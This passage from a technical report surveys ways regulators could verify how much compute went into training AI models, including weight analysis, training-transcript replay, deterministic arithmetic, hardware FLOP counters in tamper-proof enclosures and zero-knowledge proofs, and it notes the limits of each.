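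Fine-tuning with an adapter avoids the problem of the unknown starting point. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter adds a change ΔW = BA to a weight matrix W, where B and A are much smaller matrices. ΔW is therefore the entire change that fine-tuning made to W.

In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) tried to work out from ΔW how many images a developer had used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, as references. For each layer of a new model, they calculated the singular values, found the reference model with the most similar values in that layer, and noted how many images it had been fine-tuned on. Their prediction was the number that came up in the most layers.

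| Range of dataset sizes | Possible answers | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 images | 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1–50 images | 6 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1–1,000 images | 5 | 92% | 42 images |

Fewer than a hundred reference models were enough for each of these results. On a newer version of Stable Diffusion, accuracy for the middle range fell to 77%. Using different random seeds for the models reduced accuracy by about four percentage points.

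These are some of the best results in the field, but they concern the number of distinct images and reveal little about compute. In the standard recipe, each model trained for 1,200 steps regardless of how many images it had, so a model that saw one image 1,200 times used about as much compute as a model that saw 50 different images. Salama and colleagues found that the singular values were larger for smaller datasets, and they attribute this to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to a few examples. An inspector who took large changes as a sign of long training would wrongly conclude that the models with fewer images had trained longer.

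Mirroring images at random during fine-tuning is a simple countermeasure, and in the study it lowered accuracy in the middle range from 86% to 60%. Developers often do this anyway to get more out of a small dataset. Salama and colleagues mention estimating the size of the original training dataset as a possible next step, but say it would require much larger datasets and weight matrices.

### Whether two models share an origin

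If the laboratory downloaded a large open model and fine-tuned it, the inspector could check whether the shard comes from a model whose history is already public. If the laboratory uses an adapter, the inspector can compare the original weights with the published file number by number. A snapshot taken after the model's release fits the laboratory's account, while one taken before it suggests that the chip took part in the original run or had access to its results.

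If fine-tuning changes all the weights, the inspector has to judge whether two sets of weights are close enough to be related. In a small related test, Schürholt and colleagues trained a network and made a copy with the neurons in a different order, which leaves the outputs unchanged. They then trained another network from the copy's starting weights. It stayed close to the copy throughout ten epochs, although the two were trained separately. Both were far from the original, even though all three performed identically.

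Closeness therefore suggests a common origin, though weights that are far apart may still share one. A layer's N neurons can be arranged in N! ways (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so a reliable test would have to find the matching order first or use a measure that doesn't depend on order. This is harder with only one shard, because the matching neurons may be on other chips.

Sometimes the original model is not public. Salama and colleagues cite work by Horwitz and colleagues, who recovered a model's original weights from several LoRA fine-tuned versions of it. An inspector who found related versions in several places might be able to reconstruct the original model they share, but not how much compute was used to train it.

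Matching weights to a source also becomes harder as the number of possible sources grows. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifiers correctly identified the source of a small network's training data 99% to 100% of the time when there were five possibilities. With 100 possibilities, the best result was 46%, which is far above the 1% expected by chance but too low to support an accusation against an owner. For an inspector, searching thousands of published variants for a shard's source is much harder than comparing the shard with a few well-known open models.

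### What changes with a real shard

None of these experiments classified shards by the total compute behind them, and an inspector's task would be harder, partly because the models would be much larger. The largest networks in Eilertsen's collection had 390,000 weights, and a model with a trillion weights has about 2.5 million times as many. The predictors also needed from dozens to tens of thousands of reference networks with known histories. A thousand reference runs of 10^25 FLOP each would take 10^28 FLOP, so a verifier would have to train its predictor on small runs and extrapolate. Unterthiner's and Schürholt's results suggest that a predictor can roughly rank unfamiliar networks but can't reliably predict absolute values.

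Most of these networks also classified small images, while the runs that regulators care about mainly produce language models. Unterthiner and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold for networks that process language. But large language models tend to have similar designs and training recipes, which might make the inspector's task easier, since predictors did best when the networks differed only in their random seeds.

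The biggest difference is that an owner may want to mislead the inspector. Apart from the mirrored images, the studies dealt with networks whose developers hadn't tried to hide anything. An owner can choose the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, all of which affect the measurements, and many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. In some types of network, for example, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues tested their predictor on networks rescaled this way. Its estimates hardly changed when the weights were larger, but changed by more than 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the weights were much smaller.

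With random snapshots, an owner would have to keep up any disguise throughout the run. The owner might accept somewhat worse training to get misleading weights, but how much worse it would have to be is an open question.

### An experiment on single shards

Researchers could test this directly at a small scale by training language models with one billion weights on between 200 million and 20 billion tokens each. By the European Commission's second method, this takes between 1.2 × 10^18 and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. They could then set a substitute threshold in the middle, at 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and test whether a predictor can identify from one shard which side of it a model is on. A thousand such runs, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, would need about 14,500 hours on an H100 at 50% utilisation, or six days on 100 chips.

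Using one model size on both sides of the threshold would keep the predictor from identifying larger models by their layer dimensions. The researchers would have to vary the batch size, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, data and seed independently of the amount of training. Otherwise the predictor might rely on a setting that correlates with long runs. They would give the predictor one shard at a time, split as in tensor parallelism, without indicating where in the model the shard came from. They would label each snapshot with the compute used up to that point.

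How the runs are divided between training and testing also matters. Unterthiner and colleagues criticised an earlier study for allowing networks with the same settings but different seeds to appear in both the training and test sets. These networks were so alike that a predictor could succeed by recognising the settings. A fair test would keep whole combinations of settings out of the predictor's training examples. It would then try the predictor on models ten or a hundred times larger than those in the training examples, because a verifier would have to extrapolate at least that far.

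The test cases should include fine-tuned models and chained jobs. A chain of ten jobs produces much the same model as one long run, so a good predictor should give the same estimate for both. This would be an advantage over a record of a single job, which covers only part of the chain. For a fine-tuned model, the predictor would have to separate the new training from the old, or at least identify the published model that was fine-tuned.

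A second team should then try to mislead the predictor while keeping any loss in its own models' performance within a fixed limit. The first team should be allowed to retrain the predictor on the misleading examples, as a real verifier would. The result would show how much performance an owner has to give up to lower the detection rate by a given amount.

The researchers would also have to report false alarms separately from missed runs, because large runs involve few of the world's chips. In Shavit's example of a year-long run, 314 of 100,000 chips take part and the verifier inspects 771 a year. About two of the inspected chips would belong to the run. A predictor that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce 38 false alarms, so the verifier would need to examine about 40 transcripts instead of 771. The verifier would have much less work, but chip owners would still have to keep transcripts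 in case the predictor flagged one of their chips.

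## Replaying a short run from its recorded start

The most direct test of a training transcript is to run the training again and see whether it produces the shard that was on the chip. Repeating a run of 10^25 FLOP would take as much compute as the original, but a verifier could repeat the university group's entire eight-chip run in a few days on one server.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes checking a training run by repeating parts of it. The method was meant for disputes over who trained a stolen model, and for customers who pay other people to train for them. In both cases, the verifier suspects that somebody did less training than they claim, whereas a regulator would suspect that a chip owner did more.

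The trainer keeps a log of the settings for each step, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. Every k steps, the trainer also saves a full copy of the weights. After the run, the trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims a random start, a statistical test compares each layer with the declared initialisation method. If the run started from an existing model, the trainer must supply an earlier proof for that model.
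2. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next.
3. In each epoch, the verifier selects the largest movements. Genuine updates tend to be small, and a forger who skipped work would probably need bigger jumps.
4. For each selected segment, the verifier loads the saved weights, repeats the k steps with the recorded data and obtains its own result, W′.
5. The verifier accepts the segment if W′ is close enough to the trainer's saved result W, that is, if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where d is a measure of distance and δ a fixed tolerance.

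The tolerance is necessary because a replay doesn't reproduce the weights exactly. It has to be larger than the error of an honest replay but smaller than the distance between two models of the same design trained separately on the same data. Jia and colleagues measured the replay error as a percentage of that distance, using a small image network trained for 78,000 steps. The error was about 0.1% when they replayed one step at a time from saved weights. It was 96% when they replayed the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so the result was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. With weights saved once per epoch, which is common practice, the error stayed well below that level.

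### Stricter versions for a regulator

The Proof-of-Training-Transcript that Shavit needs is harder to achieve, because the cheater has a different aim. A forger in an ownership dispute wants to avoid the computation of training, so a forgery is harmless if it takes as much compute as the training itself. A chip owner who wants to hide a large run already has the true transcript, and may be willing to use twice the compute to get a false one accepted.

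Shavit's definition requires the protocol to accept true transcripts with high probability. The protocol must also be "J-efficient", meaning that a check takes at most J time, and "F-hard", meaning that it takes at least F time to produce a false transcript that lists substantially different data or settings and still passes the check. The verifier wants J to be small and F to be large.

He had no such protocol, but he pointed out some advantages for the verifier. Under his rule, every run must start from a known short seed, so the owner can't choose a convenient start. The chip's firmware can also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, which commits the owner to them. At that point the owner doesn't know what the weights will be when the chip takes a snapshot, and so can't fit a false transcript to them. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International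 Atomic Energy Agency does.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed these ideas into a protocol they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The owner hashes every example in the dataset, d_1 to d_a, joins the hashes together with a freely chosen 32-bit number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the owner changes a single bit of one example, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the entire order. The number r lets honest owners run several experiments on the same data.

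Their other main tool is a memorisation test. Networks fit the examples they have just seen slightly better than examples they have never seen. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as the average loss on unseen validation data minus the loss on d:

M(d, W) = average validation loss(W) − loss(d, W)

If the transcript is true, M should jump at the first saved copy after the model trained on d. The team tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published copies of the Pythia language models with up to a billion weights. On average, memorisation peaked at the right copy, and a sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to show it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. In the GPT-2 runs, the test could distinguish an honest segment from one in which the trainer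 had skipped 5% of the claimed data. The test uses about 1.3% of the compute of the original run.

The test is much less useful for detecting extra training, which a compute threshold is meant to catch, because a verifier can't measure the memorisation of examples it doesn't know about. Extra data does move the weights further, and replaying a segment revealed the extra data when it amounted to 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in program code. Choi and colleagues concede that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

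Other researchers forged records that passed the original Proof-of-Learning checks. Choi and colleagues report that their tests catch every forgery published before their paper, but they do not claim that the tests are provably secure.

Later work has tried to reduce the work such checks take or make them more general. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, using two standard ways of spreading training over several chips, and describe the extra work for the trainer as minimal. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses cases in which the verifier can't repeat the random start. Two genuine runs from different starts end with different but equally valid weights, so the verifier has no single correct result to compare against. The verifier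 can still check whether the record looks like a genuine run of a procedure that the trainer posted beforehand. That might help a laboratory that has lost its seed, but it is weaker evidence than a matching replay.

### Why short runs are the easy case

Shavit considered full replay unworkable for large runs, mainly because of the compute it would take. A run of 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with 3 billion weights on 55 billion tokens. At 10^15 operations per second, it takes 11.6 days on one H100. At 50% utilisation, it takes 23 days, or about three days on a server with eight chips.

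Before training, the owner would register a hash of the code, settings and data. If the verifier later selected the run, it would derive the seed, generate the starting weights, repeat every step and compare the result with the shard from the chip. It would not have to decide which segments looked suspicious, since it would replay them all.

If the replay matches, a known number of operations leads from random starting weights to this shard, so producing the shard need not have taken more compute than the replay. The match also shows that the run did not continue an earlier job, because its starting weights came from the random number generator and not from another model. To disguise a large run as a short one, an owner would have to find a dataset and seed for which a short run ends on a shard from the large run. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number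 of attempts for ordinary deep networks. They have no general proof, and the argument fails for some very simple models.

The verifier must also make sure that the program reads only the declared training data, because a random start proves little if the program can load finished weights later. The replay measures only the compute used for training, so if a larger model wrote the training text, its operations don't appear in the replay, even where the legal total includes them.

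### Replaying a random sample

A verifier doesn't have to replay every run. Suppose that owners claim a million runs of 10^21 FLOP each, and that 1% of the claims are false. The verifier picks n of them at random. The probability that all n are true is 0.99^n, so to find at least one false claim with 95% probability it needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

With 300 replays, the verifier uses 0.03% of the compute of the million runs. This is about 3,500 chip-days, which 19 H100s could supply in a year at 50% utilisation.

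The 1% in this example is significant because an owner would need about 10,000 false claims of 10^21 FLOP each to pass off a run of 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold, as small jobs. If the claimed jobs were larger, fewer false claims would be enough, and the verifier would have to replay a larger share of the jobs. The following figures are for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP and a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

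| Compute of each claimed run | One replay, in H100-days at full speed | False claims needed to hide 10^25 FLOP | Share of all claims to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 11.6 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 10^22 | 116 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10^23 | 1,160 | 100 | 3% |
| 10^24 | 11,600 | 10 | 26% |

Replaying a sample of jobs therefore takes very little compute when the jobs are far below the threshold and a lot when they are just under it. A regulator could reasonably accept full replay of a small sample for runs up to perhaps 10^22 FLOP and ask for other evidence for larger runs.

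These figures assume that every false claim fails its replay. If half of them passed, the verifier would need about 600 replays instead of 300, and if owners could reliably forge transcripts, no number of replays would help. True claims must also pass. If 1% of honest replays failed because of lost files or software differences, the 300 replays would produce about three false alarms along with about three real discoveries. The owners must register their claims before the verifier draws the sample, and the draw must be random.

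A sample also gives more evidence about the claims as a whole than about any one owner. One failed replay would justify an investigation, but it would leave the other 9,999 false claims undiscovered. A university whose runs are never sampled has proved nothing about its own chips, but it has made claims that the verifier could test at any time. That may be enough for a regulator, just as a tax office relies on most returns without auditing them.

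### Getting the same numbers twice

The 96% error that Jia and colleagues measured is a serious problem for replaying a run from start to finish. It arises because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps four digits gets 1,000 if it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 1,001. A chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order can vary with the type of chip, the software or the timing. Each difference is tiny, but training carries it forward from step to step.

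One remedy is to restart the replay from the owner's saved weights at regular intervals and allow for small differences, as in Proof-of-Learning. Replaying every segment still covers the whole run, but the owner has to store all the intermediate copies, and each tolerance leaves some room for manipulation. *OVIG* (2026) takes this approach and compares gradients within a margin set by experiment, because bit-for-bit replay is hard to achieve in software optimised for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records of a fine-tuning job, and checks the calculations within a tolerance. The customer recomputes selected blocks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or change.

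The other remedy is to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable. The verifier can then rerun the training straight through from the seed and compare hashes, and the owner needs no intermediate copies. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic options in PyTorch, a standard training library. These reduced the error over the whole run from 96% to 57% in their smaller network but not in a larger one. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

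More recent methods do better. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer carries out each operation at a higher precision than necessary and then rounds the result. It records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so that the verifier can round the same way. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), training GPT-2 with this method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the version with 1.5 billion weights produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. At that rate, a run of 110,000 steps would produce about 2 terabytes.

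Arun and colleagues instead fix the order of the operations that affect rounding and let the chip do everything else in parallel. They compared their library, RepOps, with standard software on several Nvidia chips:

| Task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
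| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion weights, with an adapter | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

Even a 67% overhead would be a lot for a small user, and the real overhead could be higher. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic, whereas the H100 speed of 10^15 operations per second applies to 16-bit arithmetic, so an owner who had to switch to 32-bit would lose much more speed. The version Arun and colleagues describe also guarantees identical results only when each run uses a single chip. The university group would normally spread its work over all eight chips, which would then also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work there but left this to future work.

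Some developers have reported much smaller slowdowns. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use deterministic software for their training runs. DeepSeek considers the slowdown minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%. If small users could get similar results from ordinary software, exact replay would be practical for many of them. But software that repeats a run exactly on one type of chip may not give the same bits on another, so the verifier would probably need the same type of chip as the owner.

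Determinism would still be the system's largest overhead, adding 5% to every run, while the replays in the sampling example add only 0.03%.

*Verde* also describes a way to settle disagreements when two parties get different results from the same job. They exchange hashes of intermediate states to find the first training step at which they differ, and then the first operation within that step. A referee only has to recompute that operation. With 20 saved states at each level, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training. After a failed replay, a verifier could use this method to tell whether a software fault or a false transcript caused the mismatch, provided that both sides used exactly repeatable arithmetic.

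### The trusted cluster

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the owner's data and weights and will keep them secret. Shavit would instead replay the run on the isolated computers that both parties trust. These computers would have no permanent storage, and either a neutral third party would run them or the prover and verifier would supervise them jointly.

When the verifier selects a run, it enters the hashes it already holds into the cluster, and the prover supplies the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, repeats the training and compares the relevant part of the result with the shard from the chip. It then reports only whether the run passed or failed. Scher and Thiergart point out that partial replay of this kind can verify practically any property of a training run, including the design of the model and the data.

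Shavit warns that maintaining such clusters may be quite difficult, and suggests one for each type of training chip. For large runs, he also considers having the prover recompute additional details in its own data centre at the verifier's request, to reduce the neutral cluster's workload. Short runs hardly need this, because a few servers could handle all 300 replays in a year. It would be harder to keep those servers compatible with every chip and software version that small laboratories use.

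### What the small user has to keep

With full replay, small users still have to keep transcripts, but the transcripts can be much smaller. For the model with 3 billion weights and 55 billion tokens, the data takes up 220 gigabytes at four bytes per token. A full copy of the weights and optimiser state takes up 36 gigabytes at 12 bytes per weight. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps, with half a million tokens per step, would require about 4 terabytes. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, the owner can discard these copies and keep only the data, code, settings and seed.

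Keeping the software working may be harder than storing the files. The owner has to preserve the exact library versions, and the record is useless if nobody can run them two years later. Training software could save most of this automatically, as it already does with checkpoints. Some data also comes with conditions, such as a hospital's duty to delete patient records by a certain date, or a licence that forbids sharing the data with anyone else, even inside a sealed cluster.

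The verifier would rarely ask for any of this. At a sampling rate of 0.03%, a group that completes 100 runs a year has about a 3% chance of having one selected. It still has to keep records of every run, including those that crashed or were abandoned after an hour. The rules would also have to deal with records lost by accident. If the verifier excused every missing record, dishonest owners would delete theirs and claim an accident. But a failed disk could ruin a small laboratory if every missing record counted as a violation. Random snapshots would limit the damage if the verifier checked other runs by the same owner whenever a record was missing.

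### Fine-tuning and the register of starting models

The seed rule doesn't work for a laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model, and nobody will replay the 10^25 FLOP of training that produced the downloaded weights.

Jia and colleagues propose a chain of trust for this situation. Each proof refers to an earlier one for its starting weights, and the verifier keeps a record of the proofs it has accepted. The chance of rejecting an honest chain grows with its length. If an honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of five passes only 95% of the time.

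A public register of starting models would serve the same purpose for downloaded models. For each model, it would list a hash of the weights, the publication date and the compute used in training. The verifier would then start the replay from the registered weights and check only what the laboratory added. Replaying one week of training on eight chips takes at most 56 chip-days at the original speed. The compute figures for the largest models would have to come from the developer's declaration or from checks made during training.

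Laboratories would also want to register their own models so that they could continue training them later. Each new entry would need to include the compute recorded for the model it came from. Otherwise, an operator could chain jobs together by registering the model after each one, and every job would pass its replay.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data by attempting tasks and receiving a score. The data depends on the weights at each moment, so the owner can't commit to it before the run starts. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend precommitment to such training, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol. They offer a partial solution for training on a sequence of datasets, in which the owner derives a new seed from each dataset as it arrives. Each dataset has to be large enough that the owner can't try every possible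 order.

In principle, full replay could work without knowing the data in advance. If the tasks, the scoring and the random choices are all repeatable, a replay from the seed would generate the same attempts. This requires exact arithmetic, because a rounding difference that changes one word can change everything the model writes after it, and the two runs would then train on different data. Replay also can't regenerate scores from human judges or responses from live websites. The owner could record those and supply them as inputs, but the verifier would have to trust that the recordings were genuine.

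### Time without a declared job

Even a successful replay leaves the rest of a chip's time unexplained. If the university group declares one run of 10^21 FLOP in a 30-day month, the replay accounts for 11.6 of the group's 240 chip-days at full speed, or 23 at 50% utilisation. The chips may have spent the rest of the month idle, serving a finished model, running a climate simulation or working on part of a large run.

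The group could declare those other jobs too, and the verifier could replay many of them. The verifier could also replay samples of the network traffic leaving the chips, a check that would not depend on the owner's list of jobs. But if an owner declares that a chip was switched off, the verifier has nothing to replay. To believe that claim, the verifier needs a measurement covering the whole month, such as a count of all the operations the chip performed.

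## Running totals of compute: hardware counters and zero-knowledge proofs

A counter inside the chip could cover the whole month, including time for which the owner has declared no job. But one chip's count does not show the size of the run, so the count has to be attached to the data. If every set of weights carried an unforgeable total of the compute used to produce it, across all chips, a small total would prove short use.

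Researchers have proposed secure hardware that keeps such totals automatically, and mathematical proofs that let an owner demonstrate a total without revealing the run.

### Counting across chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a flexHEG, a device in which an AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor, ideally open-source, that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and encrypt and sign whatever leaves. One guarantee processor could manage several chips in one enclosure, which might suit a small laboratory with a single server.

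In the flexHEG design for counting FLOP, each guarantee processor keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have affected the data now on the processor's own chip.

1. The owner switches the chip off for long enough to clear its memory. On restart, the guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor adds its operations to the count. It can take the figure from the chip's performance counters, from the programs the chip runs or, less precisely, from its power use.
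3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving guarantee processor copies any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Let L_i(s) be the count for session s in chip i's log. After a message from chip j, chip i's log changes as follows, and its total is the sum of the lines:

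L_i(s) ← max(L_i(s), L_j(s)), total_i = Σ_s L_i(s)

Here is an example with two chips, A and B, whose compute is counted in units of 10^18 FLOP. An H100 at full speed does one unit in about 17 minutes.

| Event | Log on A | Total on A | Log on B | Total on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chips start | A: 0 | 0 | B: 0 | 0 |
| A does 2 units of work | A: 2 | 2 | B: 0 | 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2 | 2 | A: 2, B: 0 | 2 |
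| B does 1 unit | A: 2 | 2 | A: 2, B: 1 | 3 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2, B: 1 | 3 | A: 2, B: 1 | 3 |
| A does 1 more unit | A: 3, B: 1 | 4 | A: 2, B: 1 | 3 |

The separate lines prevent double counting. If each chip kept only one number, A would add B's 3 units to its own 2 in the fifth row and get 5, although the two chips had done only 3 between them.

Chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so each log soon has a line for every chip in the run. After a month at full speed, the lines in a shard from an eight-chip run would total 2 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 10^25 FLOP for a 3,860-chip run. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

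The total is an upper bound on the compute behind the weights, because it includes evaluations and failed experiments from the same session, which the European Commission leaves out. The difference would matter much more to a developer just below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP than to the university group, whose eight chips would need about 80 years at 50% utilisation to reach it.

To account for a whole month, an owner could present the final log of every session in that month. If the sessions cover all the time the chip was on and every total is below H, the chip never took part in a run that had already passed H. It could still have left a run before other chips took that run's total past H. Its session would then appear in the log attached to the finished weights, and an inspector who examined those weights could find it.

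### Data that arrives from outside

Every restart sets the count to zero, so weights loaded from a disk would lose their history unless the log came with them. When data leaves the system, the guarantee processor therefore signs a certificate that contains the log. A later job that loads the file can resume the old total, so chained jobs are counted as one run.

Data without a certificate is harder to handle, because someone could present the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. The guarantee processor would record a hash of the data and its size, and an auditor could later examine a sample and confirm, for instance, that people had written the text. Alternatively, the system could delay the use of outside data. If a cluster had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be at least three months old, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. A delay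 of a few seconds might be enough to hamper clusters trying to work together in parallel. The system could let small amounts of unexplained data through immediately if it also kept a running total of them.

A three-month wait would be a serious nuisance for a lab that wants to fine-tune a newly released model. Taken literally, a total of all the compute that influenced the weights would also include the compute used to train any model that wrote part of the data, and much of the web now contains AI-written text. Regulators would have to decide which outside influences to ignore.

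### What the processor and the enclosure must ensure

The logs are reliable only if no data can reach the chip by another route. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processors encrypt the data they send so that only approved recipients can use it. By a rough estimate, encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links would require about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would require about 11%.

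The guarantee processor also needs a trustworthy count. It could check a random fraction of the AI chip's results by recomputing them, instead of relying on the chip's own counters. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and protection against software updates that the responsible parties have not approved.

The enclosure has to stop the owner from reading the signing keys or connecting wires behind the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible damage if somebody opens it, so it works only where an inspector will look. A tamper-responsive one disables the chip or destroys its keys. Some designs derive the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that opening it destroys the key. Manufacturers already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors, but AI chips produce much more heat and need more maintenance. A tamper-evident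 seal and an occasional visit would probably be enough for a university under a domestic regulator, but rival states would want stronger protection.

### How far the hardware has come

Existing chips have some of the necessary parts. Ansari considers the H100's trusted execution environment the most relevant current technology for governance because it is on the AI chip itself, but he still places this use in the "requires R&D" category. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out the protection AI systems would need against highly capable attackers, notes that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host computer's processor for memory isolation and code checks. It adds that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That is a large gap here, because the party that might cheat has the chip in its own building.

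Measurement is further along. Researchers have built a flexHEG prototype that uses detailed power readings, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements from an instrumented Nvidia H200. Neither keeps a FLOP count that follows data from chip to chip, and no published prototype appears to do so.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that custom chips built for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly funded research programme to develop the technology. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a system that needs no new chips and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure technicians had installed everything correctly.

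### Proving a total without showing the run

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this property along with two others that such a proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof the verifier accepts, and soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In the type of proof the paper uses, checking the proof also takes much less work than the original computation.

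To show short use, the owner might prove the statement "I know a dataset and a random start that lead to the weights with this hash in fewer than H operations." The owner would not have to show the data or weights to anyone, even inside a trusted cluster. But the proof has to express every operation as equations, and proving an operation takes far more work than performing it. According to Peigné and colleagues, Baker's team put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times.

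Peigné's team argues that this figure applies to older methods and proposes a scheme in which the owner proves only small, randomly chosen parts of the run. The scheme relies on Merkle trees, which combine the hashes of many items in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Someone who has published the root can later reveal one item out of a billion, along with about 30 hashes that show it was among the original items.

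Before training, the owner publishes a commitment h to the training specification, the starting weights w_0, the dataset and any limits it promises to keep:

h = H(H(specification) ∥ R(w_0) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ H(limits))

In this formula H is a hash function, R(x) is the Merkle root of x, and ∥ means joining end to end. The specification stays secret, but the limits are public. During training, the owner also publishes the roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A network tap, or a network card with signed software, separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without this outside record, the owner could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The owner then produces three types of proof:

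- The genesis proof ties the commitment to real computation. The verifier picks random examples from the dataset after the owner has published h, and the owner runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
- Step proofs cover moments during the run. The verifier picks a step and some random entries in its results. The owner repeats the relevant calculation on ordinary chips and proves that those entries are correct and match the published roots.
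- Attestations of limits keep a running total. If F(t) is the compute used up to step t, each step proof also shows that:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(specification, t) and F(t) ≤ limit

The total adds almost no work to a step proof. But it is calculated from the specification rather than measured, so it is correct only if the owner trained the declared model on the declared data for the declared number of steps. A larger model would have weights of a different shape, which would not fit the published Merkle tree. To detect extra data, the verifier checks whether the examples used at random steps belong to the committed dataset. If the owner used α times as much data as declared, Q checks find at least one outside example with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks give a 99% chance of catching ten times the declared data, but catching 10% extra with the same probability takes about 49. The network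 tap reveals extra steps, because the servers exchange results at each one.

That last check doesn't work for the university group. If all eight chips are in one server, the gradients never cross the network, so the tap can't count them. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't detect traffic inside a server.

### Which of the estimates rest on measurements

The scheme covers dense language models in their main phase of training, but not yet reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The cost figures assume a run like the one for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, with a budget of $100 million.

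| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% extra time | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software; an earlier version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Total overhead during training | About 2–10% | Estimate |
| Full proof of one training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Estimate |
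| All proofs in a typical audit | About $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget | Estimate |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months from June 2026 | Estimate |

The measured result is also encouraging for replay, since a small laboratory might own eight H100s. The test divided the weights and data among the chips but did not split individual layers. With split layers, the available repeatable settings reduced link speed by 64% to 89%, and the team proposes new software to avoid this slowdown.

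The proofs are much less certain. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné and colleagues call this the riskiest step in their plan and set a first target of one million weights. The model in their cost estimates has about 400,000 times as many. If the proof were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Producing it is one of 13 open problems they list, so 36 months seems optimistic.

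Random checks can also miss rare false steps. If 1% of a run's steps are false, 1,000 checks have only a 0.004% chance of missing them all. But if one step in 100,000 is false, 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it. This matters for a compute total because a single false step is enough to replace the weights. The verifier could reduce the risk by always checking the steps that change the weights most, as Proof-of-Learning does.

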